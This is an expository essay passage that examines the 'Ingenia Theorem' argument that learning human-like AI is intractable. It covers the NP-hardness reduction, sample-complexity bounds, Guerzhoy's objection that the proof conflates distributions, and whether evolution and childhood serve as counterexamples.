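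Learning theorists distinguish proper learning, in which the learner's output must have a prescribed form, from improper learning, in which it may be any program that runs in polynomial time. NP-hardness results for proper learning go back to Pitt and Valiant, who considered rules made of a fixed number of require-or-ignore rules joined by "or". They showed that learning such a rule is NP-hard if the learner's output must have the same form. The hardness may come from the required form as much as from any difficulty in predicting the answers.

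Nobody has proved that improper learning is NP-hard, and a proof would probably be hard to find. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a large family of reductions cannot provide one unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. The known evidence that improper learning is hard relies on stronger assumptions, such as that good ciphers exist.

Hirahara places his own result between the two. His learner may use any kind of program, but the program has to be nearly as short as possible. He calculates that if the allowance for longer programs could be raised to a factor of 1.01n, the theorem would settle the major open question of whether the existence of NP problems that are hard in the worst case implies the existence of ones that are hard on average. The size limit would therefore be hard to remove from the proof. Keeping it lets van Rooij and colleagues rely on a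 safer assumption than cryptographers do, but they prove something weaker about learning.

### How a fast learner would solve Perfect-vs-Chance

The remaining step is to show that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning would give a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose such a learner exists, with success probability δ = 0.01 and margin ε = 0.05. The solver works as follows.

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the answers y as behaviours. There are then only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, and exactly one is correct in each situation, so the chance level is 1/2. Set K equal to k. In the perfect case, the learner now has a 1% chance of producing a program that is right at least 55% of the time.

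2. Run the learner 459 times, with new samples each time. In the perfect case, the probability that every run fails is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. (With 458 runs, it would be just over 1%.)

3. Test each of the 459 programs on new samples and record how often it gives the correct answer. It is important not to reuse the samples from which the learner worked, since a program might simply have memorised them.

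4. Take the program with the highest score. If the score is above 52.5%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

Each program must be tested on enough samples that luck does not decide the result. By Hoeffding's inequality, one program's score on t samples differs from its true accuracy by more than 0.02 with probability at most 2e^(−0.0008t). The probability that this happens for any of the 459 programs is at most 459 times that bound. About 14,300 samples per program, or roughly 6.6 million in total, are enough to reduce it to 1%.

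In the perfect case, at least one program probably has a true accuracy of 55% or more, so its score will be at least 53%, above the threshold. In the chance case, no program of at most k bits has a true accuracy above 50.1% (taking n = 100 and γ = 1/2 as before), so no score will exceed 52.1%. The solver is right with probability at least 98% in the perfect case and at least 99% in the chance case, and BPP requires only two-thirds.

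In the chance case, Dr. Ingenia's guarantee that a suitable program exists does not hold. The learner might then run forever or produce a program that is too long or too slow, so the solver stops the learner at its normal time limit and discards any such program. The learner doesn't need to produce anything useful in this case, because no acceptable program could score well enough to make the solver give the wrong answer.

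The same procedure works for smaller δ(n) and ε(n), but it takes longer, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/δ(n) and the number of test samples per program roughly in proportion to 1/ε(n)². For δ(n) = 1/n² and ε(n) = 1/n, with n = 100, the solver needs about 46,000 runs and half a million test samples for each. The definition requires both functions to be non-negligible so that these numbers grow only polynomially with n. If δ(n) were 1/2ⁿ, the solver would need about 6 × 10³⁰ runs at n = 100, and a fast learner would no longer give a fast solver.

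Since every part of the procedure runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time learner for AI-by-Learning would give a polynomial-time randomised method for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. By Hirahara's theorem, every problem in NP would then have such a method too. So if NP is not contained in BPP, no such learner can exist.

### What follows if D can be any source

Setting K equal to k in the first step works without further argument if Dr. Ingenia writes her programs in a general-purpose programming language. The theorem is also meant to cover an engineer who considers only neural networks or logical circuits. But as Hirahara notes, programs can represent functions more concisely than circuits can. A function with a perfect program of k bits may therefore have no circuit with a description that short, so the learner would be looking for a circuit that does not exist. K would have to be larger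 than k, and Hirahara's theorem allows only a limited increase. He also proves a separate theorem that covers circuits directly, but it gives a weaker bound on how much better than chance small circuits can do.

The reduction is valid for general-purpose programs if the learner must work for every source of examples that a fast program can generate. The Ingenia Theorem then becomes the claim that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no polynomial-time learner succeeds at AI-by-Learning for every samplable distribution D and every limit K for which a suitable program exists.

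Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work on this reading. He quotes the original paper's appendix, which requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution" it samples from. He thinks the name AI-by-Learning is then misleading, because the problem is the general one of learning an efficient function from examples, and computer scientists have known since Valiant that some such functions cannot be learned efficiently. The Ingenia Theorem does add something to Valiant's observation, which relied on the security of ciphers. It needs only the weaker assumption about NP and BPP, although it also needs the limit on program size.

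The theorem also does not identify which source of examples a given learner will fail on. For every fast learner there is some D and some K on which it fails, but a different learner may succeed there, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. The proof reaches its contradiction when the learner receives Hirahara's encrypted shares. A learner that handled human conversation well but failed on encrypted shares would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist without contradicting the reduction.

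## Whether the theorem implies exponential time and exponential data

If D may be any source of examples, the Ingenia Theorem rules out learners that succeed on every source in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that scaling up to situations of human complexity will take astronomical resources, "such as time and number of samples", though they allow that engineers might solve the problem for "trivially simple situations (small n)". The claim about time needs a stronger assumption than the theorem's and an actual value of n. The claim about samples does not follow, and it is wrong for the sources that the proof uses.

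### From "not polynomial" to "exponential"

Van Rooij (2018) gave the usual short version of the argument in lecture slides, that if P and NP differ, NP-hard problems "require exponential time (or worse)". But nobody has shown that this assumption rules out methods for these problems that take, say, n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows more slowly than an exponential.

Researchers usually get an exponential lower bound by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every bracket of a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", with three conditions in each bracket. With v variables there are 2ᵛ choices. The best known methods reduce this to roughly 1.3ᵛ steps, which is still exponential. Under the hypothesis, every method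 needs at least 2^(cv) steps on some formulas, for some constant c above zero. This would imply that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved the converse. Since learners may use randomness, an argument about AI-by-Learning needs a version of the hypothesis that also covers randomised methods.

Even then, the lower bound depends on how much the reduction from one problem to another lengthens the inputs. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with v variables into situations of n = v² bits. The hypothesis then implies that a learner needs about 2^(c√n) steps, because a faster learner would solve the formula in less time than the hypothesis allows. If the situations had v¹⁰ bits, the exponent would shrink to c times the tenth root of n. With c = 1 and situations of ten billion bits, that bound is 1,024 steps, fewer than it takes to read one situation. This loss doesn't matter for proving NP-hardness,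 because any fixed power of v is still polynomial.

Hirahara's encrypted shares also make the inputs much longer. In the earlier example of a safe with 100 members of staff and keys of 1,000 bits, each situation is 100,100 bits long. Hirahara's solver, who knows all the keys, could answer the question by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ groups of staff. That is too many to try in practice, but far fewer than 2^(100,100), so examples of this kind cannot show that the time grows like 2ⁿ.

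### Growth rates and actual costs

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, the preprint of van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article for psychologists, says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The sun has about five billion years left, in which a computer that performs a billion steps a second would complete about 1.6 × 10²⁶ steps. The table shows how large n must be before various running times exceed that number.

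| Steps needed | Growth | n at which the sun dies first |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | exponential | 88 |
| n¹⁰ | polynomial | about 420 |
| n^(log₂ n) | superpolynomial | about 640 |
| 2^(√n) | superpolynomial | about 7,600 |
| 2^(n/1000) | exponential | about 87,000 |
| n³ | polynomial | about 540 million |

The theorem excludes the two polynomial rows and leaves the other four open. Those four differ enormously at realistic sizes. A 1,000-word conversation is about 48,000 bits as plain text. A learner that needed 2ⁿ steps would never finish processing it, but one that needed 2^(n/1000) steps would finish in a little over three days. A problem that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable, although it becomes infeasible at smaller sizes than three of the four superpolynomial ones.

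The theorem is compatible with a learner that is fast at every size anyone will ever encounter. For example, a learner that takes n³ steps for situations of up to a billion bits and 2ⁿ steps beyond that has an exponential running time. Complexity theorists do not expect natural problems to behave like this, but they base that expectation on experience with other problems. A single training run, on situations of one maximum length, also has no growth rate, so to show that it must fail, someone would have to calculate a lower bound for that length.

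Van Rooij and colleagues similarly predict that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This doesn't distinguish a nearly perfect imitation of a person from a poor one. There are 2ⁿ situations of n bits, so even a program that goes wrong in one situation in a million is wrong in exponentially many, or about 10²⁴ at n = 100.

Hard cases may also be rare. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling one particular formula hard because SAT, the general problem of satisfying such formulas, is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). The formula is easy if each bracket has only two conditions. If a bracket reads "A or B", making A false forces B to be true, which may force a choice in another bracket, and a program can follow these chains quickly. With three conditions, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two. The forum post *10 quick takes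 about AGI* likewise says that someone may still solve a particular instance of an NP-hard problem by exploiting a regularity in it, or by using a heuristic or an approximation.

The Ingenia Theorem rules out some of these workarounds. Dr. Ingenia's learner may already use randomness, and it only has to beat chance by a small margin, so a rough approximation would be good enough. But the theorem does not rule out a learner that exploits a regularity in the one source its designer cares about.

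### Why the hard cases need few samples

The bound for finite classes gives a definite answer about data. One example is Perfect-vs-Chance with programs of at most k = 1,000 bits and a solver with unlimited time.

1. The solver draws 1,021 samples and runs every program of at most 1,000 bits on all of them. It stops any program that exceeds the time limit for efficient programs.

2. If at least one program gives the correct answer on every sample, the solver answers "perfect". Otherwise it answers "chance".

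In the perfect case, the solver is always right, because the perfect program passes. In the chance case, the solver is wrong only if some program passes by luck. Each program's chance of being right on a single sample is barely above 1/2, so its chance of passing all 1,021 is about 1/2¹⁰²¹. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, so the chance that any of them passes is at most about 2¹⁰⁰¹/2¹⁰²¹ = 1/2²⁰, or one in a million.

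This ignores the tiny amount by which a program may beat 1/2 in the chance case. With γ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, that amount makes no visible difference. At n = 100, it means the solver needs three more samples to keep the risk below one in a million.

Each additional bit of program length requires only one more sample but doubles the number of programs to test. With k = 2,000, the solver needs 2,021 samples. As in the earlier cipher example, the samples contain enough information to settle the question. The hardness is entirely in the search, so collecting more data would not remove it.

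### Samples for AI-by-Learning

The same method works for AI-by-Learning if each situation has exactly one correct behaviour. The learner scores every program of at most K bits on t samples and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose the best program beats chance by ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, every score is within ε/4 of the program's true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − β, if

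t ≥ 8(ln |H| + ln(2/β)) / ε².

The chosen program then beats chance by at least ε/2. Halving the margin doesn't affect the theorem, which is meant to hold for any non-negligible margin. With K = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, about 2.2 million samples are enough. This learner succeeds 99 times out of 100, although Dr. Ingenia's learner needs only a small chance of success.

Since ln |H| is roughly 0.7 times K, the number of samples grows in proportion to K/ε², or to Kn² if ε shrinks like 1/n. It is then polynomial in n as long as K is, and a polynomial-time learner could not write down a program of more than polynomial length. If the theorem limited the number of samples instead of the running time, it would be false for sources with one correct behaviour per situation.

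A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. A program of a trillion 16-bit numbers has K = 1.6 × 10¹³, and with ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ samples. That many would be enough for any source with one correct behaviour per situation. A learner whose inductive bias suits its source may need far fewer, but the formula does not give that smaller number.

Scoring becomes less reliable when people might respond to a situation in several ways. Each sample shows only one human response, so a program that gives a different but equally human one is marked wrong. If r acceptable behaviours are equally common, a program's expected score is its true rate of human-like behaviour divided by r, and the learner needs up to r² times as many samples. For long replies, r may grow exponentially, and then this calculation no longer gives a polynomial number of samples.

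The learner could instead search for a program that produces the whole range of human responses in the right proportions. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to the program's length, by similar bounds for finite lists of probability distributions. Computationalism implies that such a program exists, though it may be longer than K. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses only sources with one correct behaviour per situation, so it cannot show that sources with more than one require exponential data.

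### When the claim about samples could hold

Van Rooij and colleagues may have in mind a more limited learner, whose total running time is at most polynomial in n and in the number of samples it reads. If it read only polynomially many samples, it would finish in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. It would therefore need a superpolynomial number of samples on some sources. But on the sources in the proof, once the learner has a few more samples than the program has bits, further samples would add almost no information and would mainly raise the limit on its running time.

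The claim also holds for a learner that memorises, if all 2ⁿ situations are equally likely. But the theorem is supposed to cover every method Dr. Ingenia might use, including methods that generalise. Her limit on program size would also rule out a table with that many entries, unless she could compress it.

Guerzhoy suspects that an idea of this kind underlies the paper. In his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, he reads the paper as implicitly claiming that language models, like n-gram models, need exponentially many data points. He suggests that the claim may come partly from the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for language models that stitch together pieces of text without reference to meaning. Guerzhoy interprets the phrase as comparing language models to n-gram models.

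Guerzhoy distinguishes this claim about data from one about what a model can represent. An n-gram model, which uses only the previous few words, cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much text it is trained on. A neural network may be able to represent a procedure for addition, and the question is then whether it can learn the procedure from a feasible number of examples. Guerzhoy thinks intuitions from simpler models are arguably correct early in a language model's training but become less so as training time and data increase.

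Van Rooij and colleagues do not mention n-gram models in their argument for the theorem, so this is only an interpretation. Van Rooij and Guest came closer to the idea in their preprint. They gave a large language model as an example of a "compressed version" of a huge look-up table, one that guesses the entries it has not seen. They used the comparison to argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it, not to discuss how much data a model needs. The published article leaves the comparison out.

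However, compression greatly reduces the amount of data needed, because the bound for finite classes depends on the length of the compressed program, not the number of rows in the table.

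## Whether the proof is about human behaviour

Even without the claim about data, the Ingenia Theorem rules out a fast (polynomial-time) learner that succeeds on every samplable source of examples, meaning every source whose examples a fast program could generate. Whether it also rules out a fast learner of human behaviour depends on what D stands for. Guerzhoy's central objection is that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things.

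### One letter for two distributions

The objection runs as follows.

1. In the informal problem, D is human behaviour. The authors write that it captures the behaviours "that humans may display in different possible situations". Since they grant computationalism, they assume that some computation generates D, either the mind of one person or the minds of a finite group.

2. In the formal problem, D is only something to sample from. The definition gives the learner a whole number K and a way of drawing examples, and it does not mention people.

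3. In the proof, D is whatever source comes with an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The authors take an arbitrary instance and pass its examples to the learner. In the hard instances, these are Hirahara's encrypted shares.

4. A learner could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on encrypted shares without contradicting anything in the proof.

Anyone can check the description of D against the paper. The last step is a matter of logic. Assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, the proof establishes this:

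For every fast learner, there is a source on which it fails.

The headline needs something else:

There is one source, human behaviour, on which every fast learner fails.

The second statement does not follow from the first. For example, every member of a chess club may have lost to some other member even though nobody has beaten everyone else.

Reductions normally avoid this gap by translating one problem into the other. In the earlier example about dividing a list into two equal groups, each list became a real question about whether some numbers add up to a target. A reduction to human behaviour would have to turn each sample (x, y) into a situation and something people would do in it. A program that had learned to imitate people could then also work out y from x. The proof calls x a situation and y a behaviour but leaves both strings as they were. That is enough if "situation" and "behaviour"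 are just labels for strings, but it does not turn an encrypted share into something a person would say.

The proof can work if D may be any samplable source, but it then shows only that some functions are infeasible to learn. If D is human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to AI-by-Learning.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a post on X by van Rooij both imply that requiring D to be samplable in polynomial time matters. This condition excludes some sources. Human behaviour probably satisfies it, if cognition is itself a fast computation, but so do encrypted shares, which Hirahara's procedure generates quickly. Guerzhoy adds that the condition allows sources full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce. Because it does not exclude the hard cases in the proof, it cannot show that those cases have anything to do with human behaviour.

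Writing "let D be human behaviour" into the formal definition would not help either. The paper defines a problem as tractable if a fast method for it can exist, whether or not anyone knows the method. Suppose D is the behaviour of one particular group of people, in situations up to some maximum length, and K is fixed. Dr. Ingenia knows that some program of at most K bits imitates these people well enough. A method that ignores all its examples and prints that program would then solve the problem almost at once. Nobody can write this method today, because they would already need the program, but it exists as a mathematical object, so the problem would count as tractable.

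Complexity theory gives informative answers only when one method has to handle many different inputs. A repaired theorem would have to cover a family of human sources, such as the behaviour of every possible person or culture, and its proof would have to show that this family contains hard cases.

### The same proof applied to photographs

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with something computers have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported training a neural network to label such photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the same network, which has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, as an example of how large AI programs can be.

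With photographs in place of situations, the argument reads like this.

1. A situation is a photograph, written as a string of bits, and a behaviour is a label. D is the source of labelled photographs. With 1,000 possible labels, the chance level is 0.1%.

2. Suppose some fast learner can find a program of at most K bits that labels new photographs slightly better than chance.

3. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, give its examples to this learner as if they were labelled photographs, and use the resulting programs to decide between the two cases, as in the original proof.

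4. This would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem. So no fast learner can label photographs.

The original proof uses no property of D except that a fast program can sample from it, so the reasoning here is equally good. But the conclusion is false in practice. The mistake is easier to see here because the strings the learner receives in step 3 are not photographs.

The authors allow that engineers might succeed in "trivially simple situations", but they measure simplicity by length in bits, and photographs are too long to count as simple. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, or 25 times as many as a 1,000-word conversation stored as plain text.

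Guerzhoy concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the formal problem does not capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof contains an error, or the network learned ImageNet even though the task is intractable. He considers the last possibility remote. To exclude it, he suggests the much easier task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

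A learner can master this task quickly, although the same substitution would "prove" that none can. If it considers every whole number from 0 to 255 as a possible cut-off, with either side counting as bright, it has only 512 rules to test. By the bound for finite classes, about 1,100 examples give it a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99% of the time. Larger pictures don't require more examples, and the running time grows only in proportion to picture size, so the task doesn't become intractable at some larger n.

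Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that labelling photographs is a closed task, whereas human cognition is open-ended. They contrast people with chess programs, which work with a fixed board and a small set of rules. They also apply the theorem to single capacities, including perception, which they also consider open-ended. Choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 labels would not count as perception in this sense.

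However, the proof doesn't use open-endedness. In the formal problem, a situation is any string of n bits, and the proof has only two possible behaviours. A different proof that relied on the open-endedness of human cognition might still hold after the substitution, but nobody has offered one.

The substitution shows that the conclusion does not follow from the proof, but the conclusion could still be true. Guerzhoy points out that image recognition in general is still unsolved, and he does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. He asks only that anyone who calls a particular task intractable base that claim on the structure of the task.

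### Human generality

Neither van Rooij nor any of her co-authors appears to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, although van Rooij was still defending the conclusion in June 2026. The best defences therefore have to come from the original paper or from repairs that Guerzhoy considers.

One defence is that human behaviour is so varied that D is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human intelligence as "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". A person can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the incident in a novel. People can also, in principle, produce infinitely many different sentences and thoughts. If any problem can come up in human life, a system that learns human behaviour might seem to need to be able to learn anything.

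A source can contain an enormous variety of situations and still follow a simple rule. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits each, and the method for addition that children learn at school works for all of them. How hard a source is to learn depends on the relation between situations and behaviours, which in human life is highly structured. Guerzhoy mentions chess, where any model of human moves has to take account of the rules. There are 4,032 ways to choose a starting square and a different destination square on a chessboard, but only 20 of them are legal first moves for White. He also points out that natural images have a hierarchical structure, which limits the possible situations when those situations are images.

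The theorem gives another reason to doubt that human cognition is general in the required sense. Van Rooij has defended the idea that human cognition is tractable, and the proof allows for this. If people learn by a fast computation, they cannot learn from every samplable source either, unless NP is contained in BPP. Someone who had to learn from encrypted shares without any of the keys would presumably have to guess. People can play chess and write novels, but that takes far less generality than learning from every samplable source.

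None of this proves that human behaviour is easy to learn. A cipher also has plenty of structure and a short description, but it is designed to be infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy's point is that anyone who claims human behaviour is hard to learn has to supply the argument. He says a proof that D is "almost" arbitrary in some interesting way would be a remarkable result, but that the paper does not contain one.

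### Hard calculations with pen and paper

A more specific defence relies on people's ability to follow instructions. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Van Rooij and colleagues mention this to explain why Dr. Ingenia's programming language should ideally be able to express any computation. Guerzhoy considers whether this ability could also repair the proof. If people can execute any algorithm, some of their behaviour could be the output of algorithms that no fast learner can recover from examples.

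People can compute some of the functions in the proof. In the earlier example of a safe with 100 members of staff and 1,000-bit keys, two particular people can open the safe together. A clerk who holds both their keys can find the secret bit by checking whether the sum of certain bits of the input is odd or even. About half the bits of each key are 1, so the clerk has to add roughly 1,000 bits, which takes about 17 minutes at one bit a second. Human behaviour in such an office could therefore be exactly the kind of source that Hirahara constructed.

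Guerzhoy's first answer is that people have limited working memory, so the clerk would probably have to write down intermediate steps, and a record of human behaviour might include them. He says this may make the learning problem easier. In the case of the safe, it makes the problem much easier, because the clerk's worksheet lists the positions of the bits to add, which are the positions where the two keys contain a 1. A single complete worksheet therefore gives the learner both keys, and with them the short program it would otherwise have to search for.

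If the data leave out the intermediate steps, the learning problem may no longer be a natural one. Guerzhoy's extreme example is the one-time pad, a secret string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of the pad and never reuses the pad. A learner that sees the messages and the encrypted results, but never the pad for the next message, cannot predict the next result, because it looks random without the pad.

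Unlimited time and data would not prevent this failure, so it is not due to intractability. It also does not fit Dr. Ingenia's problem, because the paper counts a behaviour as human-like if a person might display it in that situation. A person with an unknown pad might write any string of the right length, so a program that tossed coins would always produce a human-like response. Guerzhoy considers predicting the real output neither a natural nor an interesting task.

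He accepts that someone might distinguish less extreme cases from the one-time pad, but says this argument still has to be made. The best candidate for such a case is a person who encrypts many messages by hand with the same secret key and leaves no worksheets. A short program can reproduce this person's output, but if good ciphers exist, no fast learner can find that program, so this human behaviour is infeasible to learn.

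The learner fails, though, because it cannot find one person's secret key. A colleague without the key could not predict the output either, and nobody would conclude that the colleague lacked a human mind. An AI system could do the same job with its own key. A repaired proof would therefore have to show why a human-like system needs to reproduce the secrets of the particular people in its data.

Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms, and suggests that they may only use known algorithms or close variants of them. One known algorithm is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles an input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Inferring such a function from inputs and outputs alone may be infeasible. But the hash functions in common use are public, and a learner that has their code among its examples does not need to infer them.

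Guerzhoy thinks learning would very likely be tractable in the most favourable case, where the data contains Python code for every algorithm that people execute. He acknowledges that no existing code generates human-like behaviour in general, and that nobody has shown that such code can be written. His point is about the complicated procedures that people knowingly follow, for which code usually exists.

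The paper's low standard of success creates another difficulty for this defence. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a small margin, averaged over all the situations in D. Suppose that 90% of human situations consisted of ciphers, on which the program did no better than guessing, and that it beat chance by 0.5 on the other 10%. Its overall margin would be 0.05, which is still good enough. D as a whole would be hard to learn only if such calculations took up almost all of human life.

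A different theorem could require the program to be human-like in every kind of situation, which would be closer to what most people mean by AGI. The low standard is a serious obstacle for a proof based on a few hard activities, because it allows Dr. Ingenia to fail at those activities completely.

### Learning without a description of the source

A third defence is that Dr. Ingenia does not know the distribution D. Nobody can write down a mathematical description of human behaviour, so developers cannot design a learner around one. Developers also often present their methods as general. It may then seem fair to require the learner to succeed on any distribution, as the appendix to the original paper does.

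Developers may need a system to work on only one source of data, even if they cannot describe that source. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had no formula for the distribution of photographs. They used a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture. This design suits photographs because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. A detector that covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours has 363 adjustable numbers, apart from a constant, while one that covers a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The designers used a rough fact about photographs to reduce what the network had to learn, and they did not need the same network to learn encrypted shares as well.

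The defence does work against anyone who claims to have a universal learner, one that quickly finds a program of at most K bits for every source that has such a program. If NP is not contained in BPP, the theorem refutes this claim. But a company that calls its method general usually means something much weaker, for example that it works on text, pictures and sound.

Developers cannot prove that their methods will lead to AGI, so they are not entitled to call it inevitable. But a method can work without such a proof. The engineers who trained the ImageNet network had no proof that it would succeed, and that did not make their task intractable.

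### Barriers to a repaired proof

Guerzhoy does not claim that the proof can be repaired. He thinks it makes sense to look for a reduction from a known hard problem to learning real human behaviour, although the search will fail if that task is not NP-hard. He describes three barriers.

One problem is that a proof needs a precise definition of "human-like". Without a mathematical definition of D, nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning it, though Guerzhoy allows that it might be possible to check such a reduction empirically. But if a complete definition took the form of an exact and fast procedure for generating human behaviour, it would already be a human-like program, and whoever wrote it would have built something that, according to the theorem, is infeasible to find. A proof would probably have to use a partial description instead, based on some property that human behaviour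 demonstrably has and that is enough to make a source hard to learn.

In his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy discusses a possible standard for human-level language. A system would meet it if people could not distinguish its language from a human's in any context, including live conversation and questioning by experts. He notes that not all sceptics would accept this extended Turing test. It would also be of limited use in a proof, because it is a way to judge a finished system and does not describe D in terms that a reduction could use. He expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a formal proof that it is human-level.

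A proof about all human behaviour looks very difficult, so one might instead try to show that some subset of it is unlearnable. Choosing the subset is another barrier, because anyone free to choose the examples can make learning impossible, as with the one-time pad. Guerzhoy therefore asks for a subset that is interesting in itself.

The argument may be most promising for things that people do without being able to say how, such as recognising a face or noticing that a sentence sounds wrong. These abilities clearly matter to whether a system is human-like, and Guerzhoy's point about written intermediate steps does not apply to them because people produce no such steps. To complete the argument, someone would have to show that the hidden computations behind these abilities are as hard to infer from examples as ciphers are. The original paper does not argue for this.

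The third barrier is inductive bias. It does not matter in the original proof, because the hard source may depend on the learner. Once D is human behaviour, the source is fixed, and a proof has to address the possibility that some learner's bias happens to suit that behaviour. The no-free-lunch theorems do not exclude this.

Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for AGI, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible. Goldblum and colleagues' image networks provide some evidence for optimism, because they succeeded on tables of data, which their inductive bias wasn't designed for. That evidence is limited, since predicting airline delays is a very different task from holding a conversation.

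Guerzhoy traces the issue to the philosopher David Hume. Automatic learning from examples works, to whatever extent it does, because of how our universe happens to be, and logic does not guarantee it. Any argument that learners must fail in our universe therefore needs evidence about that universe. For human behaviour, this means evidence about how people behave, and the proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses none.

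## Whether evolution and childhood are counterexamples

The proof uses no evidence about people, but their existence is evidence about how hard human minds are to produce. Evolution produced them from single-celled life in about four billion years, and every child learns to behave like a person in far less time. Both processes are physical and have limited resources, so it may seem that producing a human mind cannot be intractable.

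Guerzhoy develops this argument in his 2026 taxonomy. He addresses physicalists, who hold that people and their abilities are products of physical processes. Some physicalists might also believe that, if P and NP differ, no physical process can tractably produce organisms capable of human-level language. Since such organisms exist, Guerzhoy concludes that such a physicalist must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds the unlikely event much harder to accept, since doubt about whether P and NP differ is only "somewhat uncommon" among researchers. In his view, sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted when they discuss language models may therefore be assuming what they need to prove.

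### What one success shows

A third possibility is that evolution faced an easy instance of an NP-hard problem, since NP-hardness is a property of the whole family of instances. Someone can find the numbers in a list of 100 that add up to a target without proving that P = NP or being extraordinarily lucky, because the list may have a regularity that makes them easier to find. Guerzhoy made the same point against van Rooij and colleagues when he distinguished the general problem of satisfying formulas from the problem of satisfying a single formula, and it applies equally to his own argument.

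P = NP would not explain evolution's success either. It would imply that fast methods exist, but nobody has a reason to think that mutation and natural selection amount to one of them.

The argument works better against the stronger claim that producing a human mind takes astronomical resources in the actual world, not just in the worst case. Evolution did not have astronomical resources. Even if 10⁴⁰ organisms had lived on Earth, each testing a new random design, together they could have covered only the designs that fit into 132 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Evolution must have done much better than blind search, unless it was extraordinarily lucky.

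Van Rooij and colleagues write that there is no way to "proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds. They may mean that no method handles every source of examples. Evolution does not refute that claim, but a company could then still succeed on the one source it cares about. If they instead mean that nothing with realistic resources can produce a human mind, they have to explain how evolution produced one.

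### Luck that observers cannot detect

One explanation is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one planet in 10⁵⁰, but the universe is big enough for it to arise on many. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose lives on one of those planets, however rare they are, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Guerzhoy mentions a selection effect of this kind but does not pursue it.

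In the forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI safety theory, defends the idea that evolution produced intelligence only by luck. She treats designing AGI as a search for a program that scores as high as possible on a mathematical measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the length of the program. If so, evolution's bounded resources would not have been enough without luck.

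In this theory, the lucky event has the same tiny chance of happening every year, so if it does happen while a planet is habitable, it is equally likely to have happened at any point in that period. It would be a strange coincidence if it came just after ordinary evolution had produced apes clever enough to benefit from it. Kosoy therefore divides intelligence into a hard part, which appeared by luck in an ape-like ancestor, and an easy part, which natural selection then improved quickly. Hands may be a problem for the theory, because they evolved only about 100 million years ago and may have made intelligence more useful. But Earth will have trees for only another 600 million years or so, and she thinks 100 million years is not a small enough share of that to count against the theory.

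The theory fits the timing partly because Kosoy added the two-part model to make it fit. She later called her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified" and pointed readers to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which discusses evidence that selection effects do not distort. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, although their lineages separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers could have existed without clever crows, so the crows' cleverness suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not rare. It is much weaker evidence about steps that only our own lineage took, such as full human language.

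Kosoy also conceded, in reply to a reader, that human-level AI could be feasible even if her conjecture is true. Exponential growth is a barrier to human-level AI only if the problem is already too large to solve at that level.

### What evolution had to find

Dr. Ingenia has to match human behaviour, whereas evolution had no particular behaviour to match, and any organism that survived and reproduced counted as a success. If a trillion different kinds of mind could have flourished on Earth, producing one of them may have been far easier than producing ours in particular. The fact that human minds evolved therefore does not show that anyone could produce them again by design.

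Because of this difference, the counterexample does not refute the Ingenia Theorem, but the theorem becomes less relevant to AGI. A company that wants a system able to do people's mental work does not need it to behave as people do, so the company too can accept any of the trillion.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict failure within the next few decades. Evolution does not contradict that prediction, because it took billions of years on an entire planet. Even a polynomial-time process can be far too slow for an engineer to repeat.

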